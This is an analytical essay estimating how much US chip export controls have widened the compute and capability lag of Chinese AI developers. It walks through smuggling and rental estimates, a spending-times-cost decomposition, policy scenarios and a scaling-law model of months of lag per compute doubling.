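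Critics can also explain either a narrowing or a widening gap. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, describe China as catching up rapidly even though restrictions have blocked its access to advanced chips. Readers can easily conclude that the restrictions have failed, though they may still have had an effect. Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, quotes Chinese experts who expect that tighter rules won't stop China and may prompt more innovation there. If the gap widened instead, critics could attribute that to American spending and quote Anthropic on America's capital advantage in support. That argument is mostly hypothetical so far, because no broad index has shown a clear widening.

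Elly Rostoum, in *Chip Export Controls Don't Work*, argues that the controls may delay China's rise but can't stop it. That claim is loose enough to fit a lag of either three months or three years. Allen, who supports the controls, also says they can only slow China down. The two barely disagree about what the controls do, and mainly disagree about whether the delay justifies the drawbacks.

Heim protects the controls in a less obvious way, by changing the measure of success. If Chinese models had drawn level in 2025, he would have said that America's much larger total compute was the advantage that mattered. He argued this in advance and gave his reasons, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse, but it does mean that model comparisons can't disprove his case for the controls.

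Miller and Anthropic disagree less than their tone suggests, because they are partly judging different things. Miller judges the controls as the government has enforced them, and finds that they have done little to Chinese models. Anthropic forecasts the effect of controls without the leaks, which nobody has yet seen in operation. Leaky controls may well have had a small effect even if tight ones would have a large one. But that doesn't support Anthropic's praise for the controls' record so far, which would require an estimate of how good Chinese models would have been without them. Anthropic's paper only asserts that they could have matched or beaten American models.

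## Why does the gap alone not show what the controls did?

The effect of the controls is a subtraction:

effect of the controls = observed gap − gap that would exist without the controls

Benchmarks can measure the actual lag to within a few months, but nobody can observe what the lag would have been without the controls. On the ECI, the observed lag is about six months. If Chinese developers would otherwise have been four months behind, the controls added two months. If they would have been eight months behind, because they found some methods only when chips were scarce, the controls shortened the lag by two months. Any error in the guess about the lag without controls causes an equal error in the estimated effect, and better benchmarks do not reduce it.

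People often draw conclusions from the gap alone. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a fall in the performance gap from 9% to 2% in 13 months as evidence that technological leads don't last. That may be right, but the gap could have shrunk even if the controls slowed China a good deal.

### No second China and no clean "before"

Economists usually estimate a missing term like this from people or firms that the policy didn't affect. China is the only country under the controls with developers near the frontier. Developers in other countries offer some comparison, but no other country is similar enough to stand in for China. With only one case, luck doesn't average out. China's best model at any moment comes from a single company, and DeepSeek exists because a hedge fund with a lot of chips decided to build language models. If its founder had stuck to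 trading, the measured lag might have been months longer under the same rules.

Comparing China's lag before and after the controls is also difficult, because the ECI record of the lag starts in 2023, after the first rule. The earlier evidence is mostly expert opinion, such as estimates that the US led by three years. Taken at face value, those estimates would mean that the controls shortened the lag by about two and a half years, which hardly anybody on either side of the debate believes.

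Patent records go back further, and *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) describes China gradually narrowing an early American lead in AI patents. That is a reason to expect some catching up with or without the controls, but patent counts can't be converted into the number of months between the two countries' models.

### The rules changed, and chips got through

The export controls have changed over time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) compares the most powerful chips on the market with the most powerful ones that the rules left unrestricted. The former had up to 3.54 times the computing power of the latter under the 2022 rules, and up to 23.6 times under the 2025 rules. The calculation assumes that the rules worked and that no company outside their reach sold comparable chips.

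The rules, especially the early ones, still allowed large sales to China. According to Allen, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion worth of products there between October 2022 and October 2023, while the A800 and H800 were still legal. An average effect over the whole period would mix a weak rule, a strict rule and a partly relaxed one, and might not describe any of them. One also can't reliably match each change in the rules to the next change in the lag, because models take time to build.

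It is also hard to establish how many chips Chinese developers had. Epoch AI estimates the number smuggled into China, but its figure leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10% to 20% of Chinese AI computing performance, and suggests that the controls may have made owners more secretive, especially those with smuggled chips, which would make the controls' effects harder to measure.

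### Other things that happened at the same time

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first rule. The investment boom that followed was centred on American companies and would probably have widened the gap in chips even without export controls. A simple comparison of the years before and after October 2022 can't separate the effect of the boom from the effect of the controls.

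Meanwhile, private money was becoming scarcer in China, for reasons that had little to do with chips. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes how Beijing began cracking down on its technology companies in 2021, fining Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. A dispute over auditing then made it much harder for Chinese start-ups to list their shares in New York. By 2024, venture capital fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state money dominated early-stage funding.

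A separate US rule has also limited American investment in certain Chinese AI and chip companies since 2 January 2025, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. An estimate of the effect of American policy as a whole would therefore combine this rule's effect with that of the export controls. In testimony to a congressional committee, the analyst Kyle Chan attributed Chinese developers' compute shortfall to the controls, weaker domestic chips and far less capital, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

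Scientific ties were also weakening well before the chip rules. In 2018 the first Trump administration launched the China Initiative, which made research collaboration between the two countries harder. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the initiative cut the first group's yearly citations by 6%. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that Chinese scientists had been citing American papers less since 2016, relative to British ones.

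Most of these events would have held China back, so attributing the whole gap to the controls would overstate their effect. But American companies also gave away models, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers built on them extensively. That would have narrowed the gap and hidden some of the controls' effect. Without knowing the size of each influence, one can't tell whether the raw gap overstates or understates the controls' effect.

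### Responses are part of the effect

To separate the controls' effect from other causes of the gap, one can hold constant any cause that is independent of the controls. But the controls may be part of the reason Chinese developers spend less than American ones. If so, comparing only developers with equal budgets would leave that part of the effect out of the estimate.

Efficiency gains raise the same problem in the other direction. If scarcity led to better methods, as Brookings suggested, those methods offset some of the damage and belong in the controls' total effect. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) regards such gains as a normal part of AI development. If that is right, they would have happened without the controls too, and they cancel out when we compare outcomes with and without the controls, whereas on Brookings's account they happened only because of the controls. A mixture seems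 more likely than either extreme, but DeepSeek's published methods can't show what its engineers would have done with more chips.

State support is one such mixture. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls clearly accelerated Beijing's existing push for self-reliance. Only the acceleration is an effect of the controls, and no budget lists it separately. Some of the extra support may not have been useful. Miller, in AI Frontiers, raises the possibility that the controls signalled to Chinese leaders that AI data centres mattered, and that state firms then bought chips they didn't need, though he calls the evidence weak.

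The controls also affect the American side of the gap. They may free chips for American customers, but they reduce American suppliers' sales, which leaves those companies with less to spend on research. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng studied what happened when Washington put Chinese companies on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence for almost any American product. The share prices of their American suppliers fell 2.93% relative to what market movements would predict, while those of Chinese upstream suppliers rose 3.48%. Innovation then fell at the American suppliers and rose at Chinese state-owned firms.

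Chinese methods also reach the United States. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers engage with Chinese open models about as much as Chinese researchers do. If the controls encouraged Chinese companies to publish their work, American developers also benefited. It is unclear how much of that openness the controls caused, because both governments were promoting open-source AI before the chip rules.

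### Why the gap can't be divided into shares

Even with perfect data, there may be no single answer to what percentage of the gap is due to chips. Suppose a developer's capability equals its chips multiplied by its talent. An American developer with 10 units of each scores 100. A Chinese developer with 5 units of chips and 8 of talent scores 40, so the gap is 60 points.

If the Chinese developer got the missing chips first, its score would rise from 40 to 80, and adding the missing talent would then raise it to 100. Chips would get credit for 40 points and talent for 20. If the developer got the talent first, its score would rise only to 50, because there would be few chips for the talent to use. The chips would then add the remaining 50 points.

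| What the Chinese developer gets first | Points credited to chips | Points credited to talent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40 | 20 |
| Talent | 50 | 10 |

Chips therefore account for either two-thirds or five-sixths of the gap, depending on which ingredient is counted first. Neither order is more correct, because some of the improvement needs both ingredients and can't be credited to either alone. Measuring capability on a logarithmic scale would turn the multiplication into addition and give chips a fixed share of about 76%, but that share depends on the choice of scale.

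Asking what would happen without the controls avoids the problem, because it removes only the controls and leaves the talent at 8. But the answer depends on how many chips the developer would have bought, so proving that chips matter is not enough to prove that the controls do. If the developer could have afforded all 10 units, lifting the controls would raise its score from 40 to 80, a gain of 40 points. If it could have afforded only 7, its score would rise to 56, and the controls would account for 16 points.

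### What econometric studies have measured

Most statistical studies in this area examine the Entity List. It names particular companies, so researchers can compare them with similar companies that aren't on it. The chip rules are harder to study this way because they cover all of China, leaving no unaffected Chinese firms for comparison.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial records from 2012 to 2024 to compare 149 firms on the Entity List with similar firms that were not listed, or not yet listed. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on solvency.

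The design assumes that firms do not change their behaviour because they expect to be listed, that listed and unlisted firms would have followed parallel paths without the listing, and that every kind of listed firm has comparable unlisted ones. A company that stockpiles chips before an expected ban violates the first assumption. The third fails for the chip rules when countries are compared, because no country comparable to China is free of them.

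The 149 firms come from a list of 1,227, and each needed at least three years of data after listing. This requirement excludes every firm Washington added in 2023 and 2024. It also excludes any firm that collapsed soon after listing, which makes the reassuring result on solvency less convincing. Albertson and colleagues couldn't see whether firms had moved business to new, unlisted companies, which would make the true losses smaller.

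Studies of innovation contradict one another. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, matched 182 listed firms with similar unlisted ones. Patent applications fell by 9.9% after listing, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. But these listings date from 2013 to 2019, before the chip rules, and losing a research partner harms a firm differently from losing a supply of processors.

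*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found the opposite. Among companies on the Chinese stock market between 2017 and 2022, being put on the Entity List raised both patent applications and research spending. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending over 2015 to 2022. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) found that manufacturers under export controls filed more patents, but of lower quality. That might explain why some researchers find a boost to innovation and others don't, though the World Bank team found that quantity fell too.

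Part of the conflict may come from the comparison firms. *The influence of the U.S. export controls against China* points out that unlisted companies in the same industries also face disrupted supplies and more expensive finance. Cao and colleagues found a modest fall in patents among such companies. If the comparison firms are harmed too, the harm to listed firms looks smaller than it is.

Studies of knowledge flows and company strategy bear less directly on the question. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared restricted fields of technology with unrestricted ones and found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields. *Does U.S. Entity List impel Chinese AI enterprises to exploratory innovation?* (Liu and Wen, 2025) studied 168 AI companies. Companies that drew more on Chinese universities tended to do more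 exploratory research, and those that relied on Western patents tended to do less. These are correlations among listed companies, so they don't show what listing did to them.

None of these studies measures how the controls affected the capability of Chinese models. Jin and colleagues come closest. They counted copied software projects around four American policy dates, but one of those dates is the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act, which is mainly a subsidy law for American chipmaking. Another fell in the month DeepSeek released V3, and that release alone could have set off a wave of copying. The team also tracked benchmark scores for Chinese and American open models, but used them to compare original releases with versions adapted by other developers. They didn't test whether the scores responded to the controls, and the scores begin in April 2023, six months after the first rule.

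## How much computing power would Chinese developers have had without the controls?

The largest Chinese developers have roughly a tenth as much compute as the largest American ones. In December 2026 the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan estimated that the top five American developers averaged 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, against 130,000 for the top five Chinese ones, a ratio of about 10 (80% interval 6 to 18). A B300-equivalent is the processing throughput of one Nvidia B300, a unit that lets analysts add up different chips. The controls can't explain the whole gap, because American companies also spend several times as much on chips. It is hard to estimate what the ratio would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy all the chips they could afford.

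### What they have now

The national ratio depends on which chips count as Chinese. Pilz and Khan get about 11 when they compare the chips located in each country, and 8.1 when they compare the chips each country's companies use anywhere. The second ratio is lower because Chinese companies rent a lot of compute abroad. If the American total were the same in both counts, rental would add about 36% to what Chinese companies have at home. This is only a rough estimate, because American companies also use chips abroad.

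Other recent estimates are similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage at nine to one in October, and Heim's 2025 shares imply about six to one. None of these ratios measures capability directly, since ten times the compute doesn't make a model ten times as good. The per-developer average also hides large differences between companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek.

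Nobody publishes a count of China's AI chips, so analysts estimate the number, usually from sales. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's accounts, including the revenue Nvidia reports from Chinese customers. About half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025 came from five large American companies, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al.) instead listed 500 individual supercomputers, but it missed most of China's.

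Smugglers and many of the companies that rent out computing power publish no accounts. Analysts therefore choose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of sellers or the chips each one handles, and have a computer pick a random value from each range many thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible totals, but the analysts choose the ranges largely by judgement.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, is the most detailed public breakdown. It estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total is equivalent to about 1.1 million B300s, because each B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s going by the chips' specifications.

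| Source of Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

A second ChinaTalk analyst, working independently, instead estimated how much compute China's AI workloads require and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the second method involves even more guesswork than the first, and the first analyst would be shocked if his total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

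ChinaTalk compares this with a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If American companies could use all the rest, the ratio would be about six. Pilz and Khan's later figure of 8.1 comes from a different method, so we can't conclude from the two figures that the ratio has risen, although it may have.

### Where the chips come from

Legal imports are the best-documented category. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, each with only about 15% of an H100's processing power, for a total of 224,000 H100-equivalents. That total understates how useful the chips are for serving users.

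Huawei makes most of the Chinese-designed total, and by rated speed it has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, according to Epoch AI. But rated speed overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910C as 77% of an H100, while DeepSeek's own tests found about 60%, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The paper also describes Huawei's software as prone to crashes. ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve users with Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

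Some of the supply counted as domestic was also made abroad. By one estimate that Blablová and Rahman cite, TSMC made more than two million Ascend processor dies for Huawei shell companies after the controls began. That would be enough for nearly all the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count, since a 910C combines two such dies. TSMC has stopped supplying the customer involved, so Huawei will find it harder to keep pace. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expects the best American chips to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times as powerful by 2027.

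Nobody can observe most smuggling directly. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth only $13.4 million in total. That almost certainly understates the trade, as C4ADS acknowledges. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, but its estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

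Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been diverted by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch AI first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that such cases reveal roughly a quarter of all diversion, a rate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. A parallel estimate, based on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each one sells, was somewhat higher.

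Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and one of them is in doubt. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, had imported at least 136,000 of them, and Nvidia's auditors couldn't find about 50,000. But Nvidia later announced that it had located substantially all of the missing chips (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

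SemiAnalysis estimates in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. A whole data centre uses more power than that per chip. xAI's Colossus needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts each, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts is about a million chips. That is above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of a year more than Epoch AI's does.

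SemiAnalysis's figure comes from a commercial database, so outsiders can't easily check it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) offers public evidence that is suggestive but weaker. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that mismatch may be innocent, because Taiwan records where it ships goods while China records where they were made, and the category also includes ordinary servers. The analysts suspect that the shipments include AI servers because goods arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit. They estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

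Remote access may be the largest source, and it was generally legal until the rule of November 2026. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 B200 chips in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 13,500 B300-equivalents, or a tenth of what Pilz and Khan estimate for the average top-five Chinese developer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the likely total at about 670,000 H100-equivalents, well below ChinaTalk's estimate of a million. The upper bound is far higher, because around nine million H100-equivalents were commercially available to rent.

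Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute, and ChinaTalk's figures give 52%. If these estimates are right, controls that blocked all such chips would have made the ratio of US to Chinese compute about twice as large.

### Four ways to estimate the missing chips

An estimate has to include the chips that the controls kept out and exclude those that Chinese companies obtained only because of the controls. If Nvidia's best products had been legally on sale, nobody would have needed to smuggle them, and Chinese companies would have rented fewer chips abroad and bought fewer from Huawei. There are four obvious ways to make this estimate.

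#### Nvidia's old market share

Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls and 50% by May 2025, according to figures that Blablová and Rahman cite. Huawei sold as many chips as it did partly because Nvidia's were restricted, so one can't estimate the market without controls by holding Huawei's sales fixed and restoring Nvidia's 90% share. Doing so would treat the 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips as a tenth of the market and put the whole market at nine million, which is implausible because it is almost half of the world total.

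Projecting China's share of Nvidia's sales forward makes more sense. If, for illustration, Chinese companies had bought a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents, they would have four million, compared with the 1.9 million they have now from legal imports, smuggling and rental combined. Even without Huawei's chips, the rest of the world would have only four times as much computing power as China.

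This method assumes that Chinese purchases would have grown as quickly as American ones. The American-led boom after ChatGPT made that unlikely. Using a share from before the boom therefore probably overestimates China's missing compute, and the error grows with each year of extrapolation.

#### What Chinese budgets would have bought

The second method estimates how much compute Chinese companies' actual spending would have bought at uncontrolled prices. The H20 allows a fairly clean comparison. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025, and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At the H100's original retail price of $44,000, the same money would have bought about 410,000 H100s, nearly twice as much processing power. Large buyers probably paid less than retail, which would make the difference bigger. But some customers wanted the H20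 for serving users, so they lost less than the comparison suggests.

Huawei's customers now also get less for their money. The Ascend 910B offered about the same rated processing power per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but Nvidia's B200 offers 2.2 times as much per dollar as the newer Ascend 910C, based on specifications and prices that Blablová and Rahman collected. The real difference is probably larger because Huawei's software is weaker.

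The cost of the controls depends heavily on the best chip China can still get. IFP calculated that matching an American Blackwell cluster with Hopper chips would cost about 50% more. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra cost at only about 20% with the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of a B300 at half the price. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centres are much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, but that unlimited access to the H200 would make the race in raw performance very close.

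The budget method is the easiest to check because it uses real spending and prices. But it assumes that budgets would have been the same without the controls, which may have reduced them.

#### Orders that Nvidia couldn't fill

Unfilled orders seem to be direct evidence of what buyers wanted. When the US restricted the H20, Huang warned that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion. At the average price Chinese customers had been paying, that would have bought about 460,000 H20s. Those chips amount to only 68,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of ChinaTalk's total, so by this measure the controls had little effect.

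Orders understate demand because companies don't order what they know they can't have. The frozen orders were for a weakened chip, and Chinese developers never ordered the B300s they would have wanted. In November 2025, Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, reported that Chinese purchase orders had dried up for geopolitical reasons (Fortune, 2025), so the lack of orders at that point didn't show that developers had enough chips.

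Orders can also overstate demand, because buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. Some chips are also held up for reasons other than American rules. Beijing kept 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, about a fifth of ChinaTalk's total. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached the mainland by November 2026.

Black-market prices are better evidence of unmet demand. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could easily get enough compute elsewhere. But the premium also covers the smuggler's risk, and it doesn't show how many chips the same buyers would have bought at the normal price.

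#### Limited world supply

All the methods so far assume that Nvidia could have supplied the extra chips. CNAS (2026) and Adamson and colleagues point out that in a shortage, some of those chips would have come out of American orders. American developers might therefore have had somewhat less compute without the controls.

Whether China's extra chips would have added to the world total or come from other buyers makes little difference to the ratio. ChinaTalk's figures are 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China and 17.2 million for everyone else, a ratio of 6.1. If China had a million more and everyone else had the same number as now, the ratio would be 4.5. If the million came out of everyone else's share, it would be 4.3. The two results are close because a million chips is only about 6% of everyone else's total.

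Scarcity has a larger effect on how many chips China could have obtained. If Chinese companies had joined the bidding, prices would have risen, and the companies with the most money would still have got most of the chips. Half of the $70 billion that Chinese cloud companies may have spent in 2025 would in principle have bought a million B200s at about $35,000 each, not counting the cost of servers. That is almost as much compute as ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire stock. Nvidia probably could not have delivered that many in one year without selling fewer to its American customers.

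### Four times two

Of the four methods, the budget method does most to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of money. A country's compute is roughly its spending divided by what it pays for each unit of compute, so the compute ratio has two parts:

compute ratio = spending ratio × cost ratio

The spending ratio is American spending divided by Chinese spending. The cost ratio is the Chinese cost of a unit of compute divided by the American cost. It includes the effects of weaker chips, smugglers' markups and anything else that makes a dollar buy less compute for Chinese developers than for American ones.

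Suppose that Chinese companies spend a quarter as much as American companies and have an eighth as much compute. Spending accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of two comes from the higher cost of compute in China, which this example attributes entirely to the controls. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have twice as much compute as they do now, and American companies would have four times as much as Chinese companies instead of eight.

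The answer changes if the controls also held Chinese spending down. If Chinese companies would otherwise have spent half as much as American ones, the ratio without controls would be two, and the controls would account for a factor of four. The controls could also have raised Chinese spending, by prompting Beijing to pay for chips that companies wouldn't have bought on their own.

| Chinese spending without the controls, as a share of American spending | Compute ratio without the controls | Factor due to the controls |
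|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 5 | 1.6 |
| One quarter (as now) | 4 | 2 |
| One third | 3 | 2.7 |
| One half | 2 | 4 |

Every row uses the compute and spending that American and Chinese companies have today, so counting chips cannot establish which row is right.

The quarter is a round number close to the real figures. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or almost $18 billion a year, and that Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alibaba's annual budget is therefore 22% of Microsoft's. For the industry as a whole, the Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese cloud companies would spend $70 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware puts that year's spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion, so the Chinese figure is 17% of the American one.

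The American and Chinese spending figures have to come from the same year, because spending is growing so quickly. Brookings gives $650 billion as the four American companies' plans for 2026, and by October those plans had risen to as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune. Dividing $740 billion by China's $70 billion for 2025 gives a spending ratio of more than ten. Because that is higher than the national compute ratio of 8.1, the mismatch in years alone would falsely imply that Chinese companies got compute more cheaply than American ones, despite the controls.

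The spending ratio is 5.9 when both figures are from 2025. Dividing Pilz and Khan's 8.1 by it leaves a factor of 1.4 to attribute to the controls. But when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the cost of buying them appears in someone else's capital budget. It may therefore be fairer to use the ratio by location, 11, which leaves a factor of 1.9.

Even these figures don't match perfectly. The chips in use at the end of 2026 come from several years of spending, and capital budgets also pay for buildings and for equipment unrelated to AI. The figures also leave out some Chinese spending. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes a $295 billion Chinese spending plan for AI infrastructure in 2026, which can't be added directly to a comparison of annual company budgets.

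A reasonable estimate is that, without the controls, American companies would have between three and six times as much compute as Chinese ones, instead of about eight. The ratio would be six if Chinese budgets had been the same, and three if they had been nearly twice as large. Chinese developers would then have between 1.4 and 2.7 times the compute they have now. Even a doubling would take the average top-five Chinese developer only from 130,000 to 260,000 B300-equivalents, or about a fifth of the American average.

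### What policy could still change

Estimates of the effects of future policies face fewer of these difficulties, but they rely on guesses about Chinese chip production. Rhodium Group compares two American policies. Under the more permissive one, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington shuts down smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraws permission to sell the H200.

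Under the permissive policy, the ratio of US to Chinese compute peaks at seven in 2027. The strict policy raises that year's ratio to 12, which is equivalent to removing nearly half of China's compute. This fits Grunewald's estimate that almost half of China's compute comes from smuggling and rental. By 2030, the ratio depends at least as much on Chinese factories as on American policy.

| US–China compute ratio in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
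|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese production grows slowly, strict enforcement more than triples the ratio. If it grows quickly, strict enforcement only brings the ratio to five, the same as under the permissive policy with slow Chinese growth.

Rhodium's ratios aren't directly comparable to Pilz and Khan's, because a chip in Texas that a Chinese company rents counts towards both countries' totals. Adamson and colleagues give a much larger American advantage for 2026, 31 to one, but only if no chips are exported or smuggled.

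Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle somewhere between its two policies. In its first weeks, the remote-access rule's effects have been closer to those of the strict policy. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. But many Chinese customers have reserved compute in the region on five- to seven-year contracts, and how much of it they keep will depend on which licences Washington grants.

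## How much capability does more computing power buy?

Without the controls, Chinese developers would probably have between 1.4 and 2.7 times as much compute as they do now. Whether that would make their models noticeably better depends on how far extra compute advances a model. If doubling a developer's compute moved its models forward by six months, the chip shortage alone could account for China's whole lag. If it moved them forward by two weeks, even a fully enforced ban would barely show up in a comparison of models. Most current estimates imply two to four months per doubling, though they rest on a simplified picture of how developers work.

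### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how much better a model gets when its developer trains it with more compute. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their "loss" measures how badly they predict it, so lower is better. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

L = 1070 × F^(−0.155) + 1.7

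L is the loss, and F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 1.7 is loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two numbers come from experiments. The 1070 sets the overall level, and the exponent, 0.155, sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows.

Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute removes only 30% of the loss above 1.7, and halving that loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that halving a model's error rate on a test takes about the same increase in compute once errors are rare.

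Users care about what a model can do, however, and not about its loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, compared models of different sizes that the same developer had built in the same way. They modelled capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability, b reflects the quality of the methods, and k is the gain from compute. Multiplying compute by a given number therefore always adds the same number of points. The paper uses its own scale, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 appear on both that scale and the ECI, so we can convert between them. Doubling compute adds a little under 3 ECI points, and multiplying it by eight adds about 8.

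Eight points is also roughly how far the best open models trailed the best closed ones in the spring of 2026. The data are too limited to support so close a match. The value of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, the latest from July 2024, and eight times the compute is worth 6 to 10 points depending on the family.

### From a compute ratio to a lag

If a developer's methods become three times as efficient, it can train a model that would previously have needed three times the hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

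Suppose that effective compute at the American frontier grows by a factor of G every year, and that a Chinese developer always has 1/R as much. After t years, the Chinese developer has G^t / R times the effective compute that the American leader has today. It reaches today's American level when G^t equals R, which happens after ln(R) / ln(G) years. In months:

lag = 12 × ln(R) / ln(G)

If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, G is 12. A compute ratio of 8 then gives a lag of about 10 months, a ratio of 4 gives 6.7 months, and a ratio of 2 gives 3.3 months.

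Each halving of the ratio shortens the lag by the same 3.3 months, so the controls' effect on the lag depends only on the factor by which they raised the ratio. We can calculate it without knowing how much of the rest of the ratio is due to money. With G at 12, a factor of 1.4 adds 1.6 months to the lag and a factor of 2.7 adds 4.8 months.

The value of G is much less certain than the arithmetic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that physical compute grew 4.1-fold a year among notable models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight to nine months since 2012, an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year. Newer estimates of this gain are higher. Ho and colleagues put it at about sixfold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver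 of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true value is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly growth in efficiency, with fourfold growth in physical compute | G | Lag if R = 8 | Lag if R = 4 | Lag if R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Threefold | 12 | 10 months | 6.7 months | 3.3 months |
| Sixfold | 24 | 7.9 months | 5.2 months | 2.6 months |
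| Tenfold | 40 | 6.8 months | 4.5 months | 2.3 months |
| Fiftyfold | 200 | 4.7 months | 3.1 months | 1.6 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag, because a developer with fewer chips needs less time to catch up. But each month of lag then represents a bigger difference in capability.

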